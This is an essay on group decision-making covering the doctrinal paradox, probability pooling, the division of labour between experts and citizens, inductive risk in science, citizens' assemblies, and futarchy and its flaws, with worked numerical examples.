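Both investors would refuse, but the pooled probabilities favour investing. Nehring assumes that the investors know each other's opinions and have nothing left to discuss, so neither has private evidence that would explain why their opinions differ.

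If they are investing their own money, a case Nehring calls *shared self-interest*, he thinks they should refuse. Neither of them believes the 25 percent figure, even after hearing the other's view. Their disagreement may not mean that either is irrational, and even if it does, people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs.

Suppose instead that they are trustees investing for a child. Nehring treats this, like judging a lawsuit, as a case of *shared responsibility*. The trustees' preferences don't count in their own right, because their opinions matter only as information about what would be good for the child. He thinks they may then follow the pooled probabilities and invest, and he accepts the odd consequence that either trustee acting alone would be right to refuse.

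The distinction explains why the trustees have no claim to get their way, but it doesn't make 25 percent the right estimate. As with rain and the hall's boiler, that estimate is reasonable only if skill at judging one event is separate from skill at judging the other. If one trustee is right about both events, the chance is 9 percent no matter which trustee that is, and the trustees should refuse for the child's sake.

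### Which procedure is more often right?

Suppose each of the three judges in the contract case has a 70 percent chance of being right about each premise, and all their errors are independent. The majority is then right about a given premise with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If both premises are true, the premise-based procedure is right with probability 0.784², or about 61 percent. A single judge accepts both premises with probability 0.7² = 0.49, so the conclusion-based procedure is right with probability

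0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 ≈ 0.485

The other rows of the table come from similar calculations.

| Which premises are true? | Correct verdict | Premise-based procedure is right | Conclusion-based procedure is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Liable | **61%** | 49% |
| Only one | Not liable | 83% | **89%** |
| Neither | Not liable | 95% | **98%** |

The premise-based procedure does better when the defendant is liable and worse when he isn't. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that the premise-based procedure accepts every conclusion that the conclusion-based procedure accepts, because a majority that accepts the conclusion also accepts each premise. It also accepts some that the conclusion-based procedure rejects. If either premise were enough for liability, the advantages would be reversed.

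Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, compare the procedures using Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns how reliable majorities of independent voters are. They find the premise-based procedure more reliable in most cases. Suppose both premises are equally likely to be true or false, independently of each other. If three judges are each right about each premise 90 percent of the time, the premise-based procedure reaches the right conclusion 97.2 percent of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 96.5 percent. If the judges are right 70 percent of the time, the two procedures are almost equally reliable. At 60 percent, the conclusion-based procedure is right more often, 73 percent of the time compared with 71, but a court that never found anyone liable would be right 75 percent of the time. The conclusion-based procedure does better with such poor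 judges only because it finds people liable less often.

A court can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. If there was a contract but no breach, it might clear the defendant because it believes there was a breach but no contract. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that the premise-based procedure is always better at being right for the right reasons. We can count a conclusion-based verdict as right for the right reasons when most judges are right about both premises. Those judges form a correct majority on each premise, so the premise-based procedure is then right for the right reasons too. It can also be right for the right reasons when fewer than half the judges are right about both premises, because different judges may make up the correct majority on each. In the example, the premise-based procedure has a 61 percent chance of being right for the right reasons and the conclusion-based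 procedure has a 49 percent chance, whichever premises are true. This matters particularly in courts, because later cases may depend on the reasons as well as the verdict.

Adding judges increases the difference between the two procedures. With 101 judges who are right about each premise 70 percent of the time, the premise-based procedure is almost certain to be right. But if both premises are true, the conclusion-based procedure is right only about 42 percent of the time, because each judge has a 51 percent chance of rejecting at least one premise.

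That calculation assumes that judges always vote for the verdict they believe. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* models voting as a game among people who all want the right answer. It finds that voting on premises makes better use of their information in any finite group, but that the advantage is usually small in large groups. Judges who vote only on the verdict can compensate by changing how they vote. Suppose a judge who accepts only one premise votes "liable" a quarter of the time. Each judge then votes "liable" with probability 0.595 if both premises are true, 0.355 if one is, and 0.195 if neither is. A large enough court would be right in all three cases, but some judges would have to vote for a verdict they reject.

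*More votes, more irrationality* (2019), a law journal article, analyses the problem using the burden of proof and favours voting on the conclusion on pragmatic grounds. The error rates give this view some support where wrongly finding against somebody is much worse than wrongly clearing them. Voting on the conclusion also lets people keep their reasons private, which may matter to those whose reasons are unpopular.

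### When one premise is a fact and the other a value

List and Pettit describe employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. In a simplified version, they should buy the guard if it would work and if the extra safety is worth the lost pay. The first of three workers thinks the guard would work but isn't worth the lost pay. The second thinks a working guard would be worth it but that this one wouldn't work. The third accepts both premises. The group buys the guard if it votes on each premise, but not if it votes on the conclusion.

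The accuracy argument supports a separate vote on whether the guard would work. That question has a right answer, and a majority is more likely to find it than one worker is, provided each worker is right more often than not. If the second worker is wrong about the guard, her mistake counts as a reason not to buy it in a vote on the conclusion. An engineer's test of the guard would be better than any vote.

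The accuracy argument applies much less clearly to the second premise. If there is no fact about how much pay the safety is worth, nobody can be right about it 70 percent of the time. A moral realist could say there is such a fact, but the workers would still have no agreed way to test who was good at finding it. The first worker has a claim to be heard because he would lose the pay, whether or not he is a good judge.

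A yes-or-no vote also ignores how much people would gain or lose. Suppose a guard that works would be worth −10 to the first worker, after counting the lost pay, and +2 to each of the others. The evaluative premise wins by two votes to one, but the total is −6. Separate pooling with equal weights would therefore reject the guard even if everyone were sure it worked. So the workers have good reason to treat the premises differently, by settling the factual question using the best evidence they can get and then weighing what each person would gain or lose given the answer.

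### Pooling probabilities for the premises

Groups can also use the premise-based approach with probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, divide events into basic ones, which serve as premises, and combinations of them. The group pools its members' credences in the premises first, and its probabilities for the combinations then have to fit the results. Two conditions apply to the premises alone:

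- **Independence on premises:** the group's probability for a premise depends only on the members' probabilities for that premise.
- **Consensus preservation on premises:** if every member is certain of a premise, so is the group.

The committee would use this approach if it averaged Nora's and Felix's credences in rain, averaged their credences in a boiler breakdown, and multiplied the two averages. This keeps the two events independent. But the same method gives the two investors a 25 percent chance of success when both say 9 percent. Averaging their credences in every combination of events would keep the 9 percent, but it would make the events look related when both investors think they aren't. Dietrich and List are willing to override agreement about combinations because it may be spurious. People can agree on a combination while disagreeing about the basic events behind it.

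When the premises have no logical connection, as with rain and the boiler, the committee could use a different formula for each. Dietrich and List prove that certain logical connections between premises remove this freedom. Under suitable versions of the consensus condition, the group's probability for each premise must then be a weighted average of its members' probabilities, with the same weights for every premise, so the group cannot rely on different people for different premises.

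Their climate example helps show why other formulas fail. The premises are that carbon dioxide is above some threshold, that a level above the threshold would make Arctic summers ice-free, and that Arctic summers are ice-free. The first two imply the third. Suppose all the experts give the first two a probability of 0.8 and the third a probability of 0.6, the lowest that consistency allows. If the panel makes each probability more extreme by squaring its odds, the first two rise to 0.94 and the third to 0.69. But if the first two are each 0.94 likely, the third must be at least 0.88 likely. Averaging can't cause this problem, because if every expert's probabilities satisfy such a limit, the averages do too.

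For yes-or-no judgements, similar conditions lead to dictatorship. If we write yes as 1 and no as 0, a weighted average of people's answers is usually a fraction, which isn't a possible answer. The average is guaranteed to be 0 or 1 only if one person has all the weight.

Dietrich and List admit that no formal test identifies the basic events. One suggestion is to count an event as basic if a simple sentence, without words like "and" or "or", describes it, but the result depends on the language people use. The choice of basic events can determine the group's decision. If the two investors treated "the investment will succeed" as a premise, they would average their credences in it and refuse.

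### Which procedure do people prefer?

In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon asked 1,092 people about a company whose seven administrators had to decide whether an employee met both of two criteria for a new position. Four administrators thought she met the first criterion and four thought she met the second, but only two thought she met both. Participants read about both procedures and rated which they preferred.

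The share who preferred separate votes on the criteria ranged from 35 to 52 percent. It was higher when people wanted the position, so that separate votes favoured the employee. It was also slightly higher when few people were likely to meet both criteria, such as being young and having strong management experience. Preferences depended much more on how simple people found each procedure, and most found a single vote simpler.

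The same person may also favour different procedures in different cases. In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon showed 260 people seven experts' judgements of an employee and asked whether the employee was "competent and motivated". Later they saw the same pattern of votes on whether an employee was "incompetent and unmotivated". In the first case, 61 percent gave the answer that follows from separate votes on each trait, compared with 45 percent in the second. Another 244 people answered similar questions with "or" instead of "and", for which a single vote on the conclusion is more likely to give a yes. Of these, 57 percent followed the single vote when the description was favourable and 44 percent when it was unfavourable.

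So people tended to prefer whichever procedure was better for the employee. They always saw the favourable description first, and Bonnefon couldn't rule out that the order had an effect, though he thought it unlikely. The participants were also outsiders answering a questionnaire, so the results may not apply to people affected by the decision.

Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2016) tested a related choice in *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*. They studied groups that judge conflicting arguments, such as arguments about whether a witness could have recognised a suspect in a dark car park. Participants generally preferred the most popular judgement of each argument to a result that contradicted no member's view, though this depended on the circumstances. The experiment didn't directly compare voting on premises with voting on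 conclusions.

How a group discusses a question may affect whether its members accept the answer. Bonnefon describes a 1991 experiment by Tatsuya Kameda in which some groups discussed the elements of a case separately and others discussed the verdict as a whole. In the groups that discussed the elements, people whose own verdict differed from the group's agreed with the group's verdict more and changed their minds more.

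## Can facts be left to experts and values to the public?

The workers choosing whether to buy a safety guard could ask an engineer whether it works and decide among themselves how much pay the extra safety is worth. Many people would divide the work of government in the same way. This is a form of separate pooling in which experts get all the weight on beliefs and every citizen gets equal weight on values.

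### Citizens choose the aims

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends this division of labour in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), a chapter of the book *Deliberative Systems*. He thinks citizens are "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims. These include what is worth having for its own sake, how much of one good to give up for another, and what the state must never do. Parties offer packages of aims, voters choose between them, and the representatives they elect bargain over the differences. Legislators, officials and experts then look for policies that will achieve the agreed aims. For example, economists estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, while voters decide how to weigh other people's jobs against higher wages for the poor.

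One reason to use experts is that policies based on the best evidence are more likely to achieve their aims. Another is that evaluating policies is a full-time job, and most people don't have time for it because they already work. But they learn about their own values and interests in everyday life. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, adds that people have more at stake in the choice of aims than in scientific debates, since scientific theories are less likely to reflect the interests of one part of society. Christiano also points out that there is no uncontroversial way to identify experts on what a society should aim for.

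The philosopher Philip Kitcher gives the public an earlier role. In his ideal of *well-ordered science*, people representing every point of view in society would learn from experts what research could achieve, then decide together which questions scientists should study.

Both versions need a way for expert knowledge to reach people who don't fully understand it. Christiano relies on chains of people whose knowledge overlaps. An economist explains a model to a policy analyst, who explains it to a legislator or journalist, who explains it to voters. Each step loses some detail. But if a party ignores what economists know, its own advisers may object, and its rivals have a reason to tell the voters. Experts therefore filter out policies based on theories that hardly any of them accept.

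In his later article, Christiano calls this model incomplete. Citizens also need reasonable confidence that the government is pursuing the aims they chose, which takes some knowledge of the facts. In surveys, between 30 and 60 percent of people get basic questions about politics wrong, and richer and better educated people do better. Politicians pay most attention to people who are watching them, so leaving the facts to experts could give wealthier citizens more control over values too. Christiano replies that people know just as little about the products they buy and still choose fairly well, because they get reliable cues from others. He thinks giving workers a greater voice at work, for example through unions, would spread political information more evenly.

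### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose the village committee asks a laboratory whether the stream beside the field is contaminated. The evidence supports a probability of 0.3. If the committee fences off a clean stream, it has reacted to a false alarm. If it leaves a contaminated stream open, it has missed a danger. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed danger cost c. With a probability p of contamination, fencing has the lower expected cost if

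1 − p < p · c, or equivalently p > 1 / (1 + c)

Nora thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and Felix thinks they are equally bad.

| | Expected cost of fencing | Expected cost of leaving it open | Fence if the probability is above | Choice at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora (c = 9) | **0.7** | 2.7 | 0.1 | Fence |
| Felix (c = 1) | 0.7 | **0.3** | 0.5 | Leave open |

Nora and Felix both accept the laboratory's figure and disagree only about values. But suppose the laboratory reports only "contaminated" or "not contaminated". It then has to decide how probable contamination must be before it reports "contaminated". Its report will support Nora's choice if it sets the threshold at 0.1, and Felix's if it sets it at 0.5. The report looks like a plain fact to the committee, but by choosing the threshold, the laboratory has already settled the disagreement about values.

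Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Rudner's classic paper on the problem, *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that because evidence can never completely prove a hypothesis, scientists must decide when it is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists were that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they considered that sure enough.

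Heather Douglas, another philosopher, argued in 2000 that these judgements arise well before scientists write their conclusions. Her main example is research on whether chemicals called dioxins cause cancer. Scientists had to decide how to classify ambiguous tissue samples from rats, what level of statistical significance to require, and whether to assume that there is a harmless dose. Each choice trades the risk of regulating a harmless substance against the risk of exposing people to a dangerous one. Douglas thinks scientists, like everyone else, have a responsibility to consider the harm their mistakes might do, so they shouldn't try to keep value judgements about that harm out of their research.

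### Reporting the probability instead

The laboratory could avoid choosing a threshold by telling the committee that the probability is 0.3. Nora and Felix could then argue openly about how bad each mistake would be. Jeffrey recommends this approach in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that might be given to children or to pet monkeys. The probability that it contains no active virus could be high enough for monkeys but too low for children, so no single verdict suits both the doctor and the vet. Applying the stricter standard to both would keep the vet from using a vaccine that is good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should assign probabilities and leave each user to decide what to do.

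Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who finds a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, which could also be a mistake. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept this hypothesis any more than the original one. Jeffrey seems right about what goes on in a scientist's mind. Ruth can have a credence of 0.3 in rain without first deciding whether she has enough evidence about her own credence.

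But the laboratory has to publish something, and publishing has consequences. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of Rudner's conclusion using the difference between private and public decisions and the form advisers' reports must take. Suppose advisers must use a scale on which "likely" means at least 66 percent and "very likely" means at least 90 percent. An adviser whose credence is close to 90 percent may be unable to tell whether it is above or below that threshold. Both terms are defensible, but "very likely" may lead to action that "likely" would not. If she considers which mistake would do more harm, her values affect the report.

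The opposing view, called the *value-free ideal*, is that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. Brown, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University, suggests that most specialists reject it, though the question isn't completely settled. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, is among those who still defend Jeffrey's approach, partly because letting values influence findings conflicts with other principles of scientific ethics.

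Jeffrey admitted that his proposal was far from ordinary scientific practice. Textbooks present Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism as laws, without giving their probability. In other cases, scientists know too little to give a probability.

### Hedged reports and the climate panel

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends the value-free ideal by arguing that scientists can express uncertainty in other ways. The laboratory might say that the probability of contamination is 0.2 on one reading of the samples and 0.4 on another, or only that it can't rule contamination out. Betz argues that if scientists hedge enough, their claims can be as well established as the fact that coal burns. The remaining chance of error would then be too small to matter to any practical decision.

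A range from 0.2 to 0.4 is enough for Nora and Felix, because all of it is above her threshold of 0.1 and below his of 0.5. It isn't enough for Ruth, whose threshold is one third because she thinks a missed danger is twice as bad as a false alarm. The laboratory could make its report safer by including less plausible readings of the samples, but if that widened the range to between 0.05 and 0.6, the report would no longer settle the matter for Nora or Felix either. Somebody has to decide which readings are too implausible to include, and the right decision depends partly on whether it would be worse to leave out the truth or to give the committee a report it can't use. Hedging therefore leaves most of the value judgements to the committee, but not always all of them.

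Betz's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The panel tries to have scientists describe what is known and leave governments to decide what to do. It instructs its authors to match their statements to the state of knowledge, using six levels. At the lowest level, they say only that scientists don't understand a process well. As knowledge improves, they can report the direction of a change, its rough size, a range, a probability and finally a full probability distribution.

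*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to "translate" its claims, and that the argument from inductive risk still applies to its work. The panel has to decide, for instance, whether the evidence is good enough to give a range. Too much caution may lead governments to overlook a danger, and too little may lead them to rely on figures that turn out to be wrong. Politics also affects the wording, because governments approve the panel's summary for policymakers line by line.

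The panel still largely separates the roles. A government that mainly fears catastrophe and one that mainly fears wasting money can use the same range of warming and reach different decisions, as Nora and Felix can with the stream. If the panel had declared some amount of warming "acceptable", it would have made that decision for both governments.

### Which questions, and which experts?

Some questions mix facts with values before any expert answers them. Calling a stream "safe" requires a view about how much risk is acceptable. A laboratory could avoid the word by estimating how many children in a thousand would fall ill after paddling there, but it would still have to decide what counts as an illness. Terms like "poverty" are harder to replace. Several measures of poverty may be equally accurate but differ in whose hardship they count.

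The facts available also depend on what experts choose to study. If the laboratory tests the stream for bacteria but not for pesticides, its report can't address Nora's concern about pesticides. Christiano therefore gives citizens some influence over research, in addition to the choice of aims. Parties and interest groups can support work on their members' problems, and people with long experience of a problem can suggest hypotheses or point out facts that a theory doesn't fit. Another chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, by Jane Mansbridge and colleagues, notes that citizens' groups and journalists can help in this way when experts are too attached to one understanding of a disease.

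Experts often disagree, so the filter may let through several incompatible theories. Christiano thinks politicians may legitimately act on any theory with substantial support among experts, even if they can't explain why it is better than its rivals. But this lets politicians choose the theory that suits their values. Suppose half the leading economists expect a higher minimum wage to cost 10,000 jobs and the other half expect it to cost 100,000. A party that favours the policy can cite the lower figure, and its opponents can cite the higher one. If the government instead gave both groups equal weight, its estimate would be 55,000 whichever party was in power. Pooling the experts' beliefs therefore keeps the two roles further apart than letting politicians choose among experts.

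But outsiders have trouble knowing what weights to use. Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, points out that two scientists' agreement counts for less if it rests on one experiment they ran together, which a citizen may not know. Christiano thinks a layperson isn't justified in taking a side just because most experts do, unless nearly all of them agree.

Citizens may not even know who the experts are. Christiano uses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition, by which experts have far more true beliefs about a subject than ordinary people do, and can test ideas and apply them to new problems. Outsiders usually can't check those beliefs directly, but they can look at an expert's qualifications and financial interests, or see whether critics can find mistakes. Scored forecasts would be better evidence, and a betting market might spare people from choosing experts,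 but some policies take decades to show results. Christiano relies on competition, because experts who support rival parties have a reason to expose each other's errors. This works best when somebody outside the dispute can recognise an error once it is pointed out.

### Do people's values shape their factual beliefs?

Citizens may also judge experts by whether they like what the experts say. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in a 2011 study of about 1,500 Americans. Participants read about a fictional scientist with impressive credentials and decided whether he was a trustworthy expert. Some read that he considered climate change a serious danger, and others that he thought the danger was still unproven. People were more likely to count him as an expert when his position matched the one common among people who shared their values. Two groups could therefore agree to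 follow the experts and still follow different people.

In another experiment, published in 2017, Kahan and colleagues asked 1,111 Americans to interpret a table of results. One version described a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | **84%** |

Participants saw only the four counts. The cream looks effective because 223 is by far the largest number, but people who didn't use it were more likely to get better. Other participants saw the same counts as data on crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so the data sometimes favoured a ban and sometimes counted against one.

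In the handgun version, people were more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics. The difference was 25 percentage points among participants who were poor with numbers and 45 points among those who were good with them. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, to defend beliefs that matter to their political group. If so, teaching citizens statistics could make their disagreements worse.

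Later work casts doubt on that conclusion. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative sample of Americans. Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook had also argued that experiments of this kind often can't separate people's political motives from their earlier beliefs. Someone who already has good evidence that handgun bans reduce crime has a reason to double-check a table that suggests the opposite, whatever they want to be true.

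People may also exaggerate their factual disagreements. John Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions differed much less when participants received small payments for correct answers and for admitting they didn't know. Some participants had apparently been supporting their side rather than reporting what they believed.

These studies leave it unclear how often values cause factual beliefs, but the correlation between the two matters for pooling regardless of its cause, as it did for Dick and Jane. Suppose the people who most dislike regulation are also the most doubtful about climate change. A government could use the experts' probabilities for everybody, but the doubters may reject those experts.

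### When citizens hear the evidence

A citizens' assembly tries to overcome this distrust by letting ordinary people question experts directly. The organisers choose members by lot and give them time to study an issue before they make recommendations.

In 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. The participants received briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Compared with a control group, their views on policy became much less polarised, and they became less hostile to supporters of the other party. But they received the evidence and met their opponents over the same weekend, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the experts.

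The organisers' choice of experts can also affect the outcome. *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing decision makers at random, quotes O'Malley, a researcher who had worked with citizens' juries and found the choice of experts "highly significant". The post recommends having advocates prepare opposing briefs, and warns that the atmosphere of a meeting can silence minority views. Opposing briefs make it harder for organisers to steer the members, but they can make a question look evenly balanced when nearly all the experts agree.

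France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which began in 2019, asked 150 people to propose fair ways to cut emissions, with help from experts and lawyers. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed its meetings, reported in 2022 that the advisers and organisers influenced the members significantly but left them free to choose. The members reached broad agreement among themselves but won little support from the wider public. Most people in France had not spent months hearing the evidence, so to accept the proposals they would have had to trust both the experts and the members.

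## Can a group vote on values and bet on beliefs?

The economist Robin Hanson designed *futarchy*, a form of government in which betting markets replace appointed experts. Voters would decide what they want, and traders would bet on which policies will achieve it. Futarchy is therefore a kind of separate pooling, in which elections combine people's values and a market combines their beliefs. Hanson first posted the mechanism behind it, the *decision market*, on 25 April 1996, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026).

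### From a welfare measure to a decision

Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a concert hall. Under the rule that Hanson proposes in *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, the decision could go like this:

1. Elected representatives define a measure of welfare, such as an index of income, health and leisure, which an agency will calculate in five years.
2. Traders buy and sell two contracts, each paying £1 for every point of the index. One counts only if the town builds the hall, and the other only if it doesn't.
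3. The first contract trades at £104 and the second at £100, so the town builds the hall.
4. The town cancels all trades in the second contract and returns the money.
5. Five years later the index stands at 107. Someone who bought the first contract at £104 gains £3, and the seller loses £3.

Hanson would adopt a policy only when the market "clearly" estimates that it would raise welfare, so the town might ignore a gap of a few pence.

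A market can also estimate conditional outcomes without cancelling any bets. In *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, Hanson uses linked contracts on whether the US will move troops and whether there will be a war. If a contract that pays $1 if the troops move costs 40 cents, and one that pays $1 if they move and war follows costs 12 cents, the implied chance of war if they move is 0.12 / 0.40, or 30 percent. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) recommends this design over cancelled bets.

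### What does a price combine?

A simple model shows how a price differs from a pool of stated credences. Suppose each trader has wealth mᵢ and credence pᵢ in rain, and bets so as to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which means they never risk all of it. At a price of q for a contract that pays £1 if it rains, each trader buys

mᵢ(pᵢ − q) / (q(1 − q))

contracts, where a negative number means selling. Purchases must equal sales, so

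q = (m₁p₁ + … + mₙpₙ) / (m₁ + … + mₙ)

The price is a linear pool weighted by each trader's money. If Nora has £300 and a credence of 0.9 in rain, and Felix has £100 and a credence of 0.6, the price is 82.5p. If it rains, Nora ends up with about £327 and Felix with £73, so she has more weight in the next market. Each person's share of the wealth changes in proportion to the credence they gave to what happened, exactly as in Raiffa's formula and Critch's priorities. Hanson wants this effect, and says that people who don't realise they lack expertise will lose their money and stop trading.

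Real traders can also revise their credences when they see the price. Felix may take 82.5p as a sign that somebody knows something he doesn't. If he and Nora have separate evidence and can each infer how strong the other's is, the price could rise above 90p, as a multiplicative pool of their credences would.

But prices don't isolate beliefs perfectly, because people also bet to protect themselves. If every trader were like Felix the farmer, who needed money much more in a drought, a contract paying £1 in a dry summer would cost about 80p, even though nobody thought a dry summer was more than 50% likely. Traders without crops to protect would have to bet enough to bring the price down.

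Hanson cites impressive forecasts by ordinary markets. For example, orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts, and betting markets beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. But orange juice prices had no effect on the weather, whereas a decision market has to estimate the effects of an act that people will choose partly because of the estimate.

### Does the price show what the policy would cause?

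Suppose the market only advises the town council, which has seen confidential accounts that show whether good or bad times are coming. The council builds the hall in 80 percent of good times and 20 percent of bad times. Traders think good and bad times are equally likely, and they know the hall would lower the index by two points in either case.

| | Good times | Bad times | Expected index |
|---|---|---|---|
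| Index without the hall | 108 | 98 | **103** |
| Index with the hall | 106 | 96 | **101** |
| Chance of each if the council builds | 0.8 | 0.2 | **104** |
| Chance of each if the council doesn't build | 0.2 | 0.8 | **100** |

The prices are again £104 and £100, but this time the hall does harm. Its contract still costs more because a decision to build suggests that the accounts are healthy. That news is worth six points, and the hall does two points of damage. The traders have made no mistake, since their contracts pay according to what happens when the council builds, whatever its reason for building.

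Hanson's slides already listed this problem as "decision selection bias". *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 blog post, gave an example in which the bias led a society to the wrong decision. The dispute intensified in June 2025, when the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight published *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. It argued that letting the prices make the decision doesn't solve the problem.

In Dynomight's example, a group wants a coin to land heads and will flip whichever of two coins has the higher-priced contract. Each contract pays $1 for heads, and the group cancels trades on the coin it doesn't flip. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads. The group should therefore prefer A. But suppose traders will discover the truth about B before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its contract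 will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and buyers will get their money back. Someone who pays x dollars for a contract on B expects a profit of

0.59 × (1 − x)

which is positive at any price below $1.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money prediction market Manifold, set up this market and arranged for the truth about B to be revealed a day before the market closed. The price of B rose to about 90 percent, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in Manifold's newsletter.

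In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that such prices are badly biased, but he said the bias comes from new information arriving after traders set a price and before somebody decides. In Bailey's market, the bias had disappeared by the close, when everyone knew what B was. Dynomight therefore proposed a variant in which, each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the truth about B comes out. A contract on B is then worth about 74 cents, so if the market closes first, the group flips the worse coin. Hanson's answer is to hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option.

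Hanson's other remedies are to announce the moment of decision in advance and to let people with inside information trade. This would work for the concert hall. If officials who had seen the accounts could trade, the prices would become £106 with the hall and £108 without it in good times, or £96 and £98 in bad times. The town would reject the hall in either case, although voters might dislike officials profiting from confidential accounts. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also says the problem is rare, but he supports this with hypothetical cases, not a record of real decisions.

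*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later essay, claims that traders can create the bias without any insiders. Suppose a city considers building a giant bronze bull, which would waste money. If traders believe that such projects win approval only in good times, they will pay more for contracts that take effect only if the city builds it, and the higher price will help get it approved. A useful rescue package could be rejected because traders would take its approval as a sign of crisis and pay less for its contracts.

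The essay's mathematical model assumes that approval is more likely in good times, rather than deriving this from how people trade. It therefore shows what would happen if traders believed this, but not that they would come to believe it. Once traders can see the prices, they should learn little more from the approval itself. But a mistaken belief about an option the city is sure to reject could last, because the city will cancel trades on that option and nobody can profit from correcting its price.

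### Deciding at random

Medical researchers separate causes from correlations by assigning treatments at random, and a decision market can do something similar. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the plans that a group would otherwise accept. In the advisory version of the concert hall, this alone would barely help, because the prices would be £104 and about £100.30. But if the second contract paid out only when the rejection was random, it would cost £106, because the council would otherwise have built the hall, so times would probably be good. The comparison would then correctly show a loss of two points.

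*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a reply to Dynomight, proposes a more drastic scheme. The group cancels 99.9 percent of its markets and can use their prices to decide. In the other 0.1 percent, it chooses an option at random and settles the bets. Since bets are settled only after a random choice, the prices estimate what each option would cause. Dynomight had suggested a similar scheme in 2022.

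The drawback is that traders have only a thousandth of the usual incentive to study the question. The post proposes multiplying the subsidy for trading by a thousand to make up for this. Insurance against a 0.1 percent chance of having to pay $10 million could cost little more than $10,000. Critics in the comments replied that traders would still have to tie up large sums in bets that almost never count.

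*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes how a bad contractor could exploit such a scheme. Suppose a city chooses between two firms by coin toss 1 percent of the time, settles bets only in those cases, and otherwise picks the firm with the higher market price 80 percent of the time. A firm that keeps its own price higher has about a 79 percent chance of winning the contract through its price and only a 0.5 percent chance of losing its stake, so it could risk about 158 times the contract's value and still expect to break even. Few firms could raise that much, but they would need much less if nobody bet against them. The essay also claims that traders would go back to guessing why the city made its choice, but this doesn't follow, because their bets count only when a coin toss made the choice.

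### Who can move the price?

Even an honest trader may find it unprofitable to correct a price. If she thinks the £104 contract is worth £108, she expects to gain less than 4 percent over five years, while a savings account paying 4 percent a year would give her about 22 percent. The town could pay interest on stakes and subsidise trading, but a market with few trades would still be easier to manipulate than a busy one.

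A trader who doesn't care which option wins may also profit from a bad choice. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof of this by Othman and Sandholm for some types of decision market. Suppose a company picks the plan with the higher price and pays a trader for improving the Brier score of that plan's forecast. She trades last and knows that plan A has an 80 percent chance of success and plan B has a 70 percent chance. Their current prices are 0.75 and 0.30.

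- **If she corrects A's price and the company picks A**, she expects to earn (0.80 − 0.75)² = 0.0025.
- **If she cuts A's price to 0.60, raises B's to 0.70 and the company picks B**, she expects to earn (0.70 − 0.30)² = 0.16.

Her false price for A costs her nothing because the company cancels that market. It would cost her money if the company sometimes chose plans at random. Later work by Yiling Chen explores this kind of remedy.

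Hanson's general reply to manipulation is that anyone who corrects a biased price can profit. Manifold's newsletter calls his confidence "completely false", even though Manifold runs such markets. It accepts that manipulators lose money over time, but they can earn more elsewhere and keep manipulating prices. Hanson also assumes that the people who know better have money. A builder who would make £5 million from the hall could profitably spend £1 million propping up its price, and a music teacher who knows that nobody will attend couldn't bet that much against the builder.

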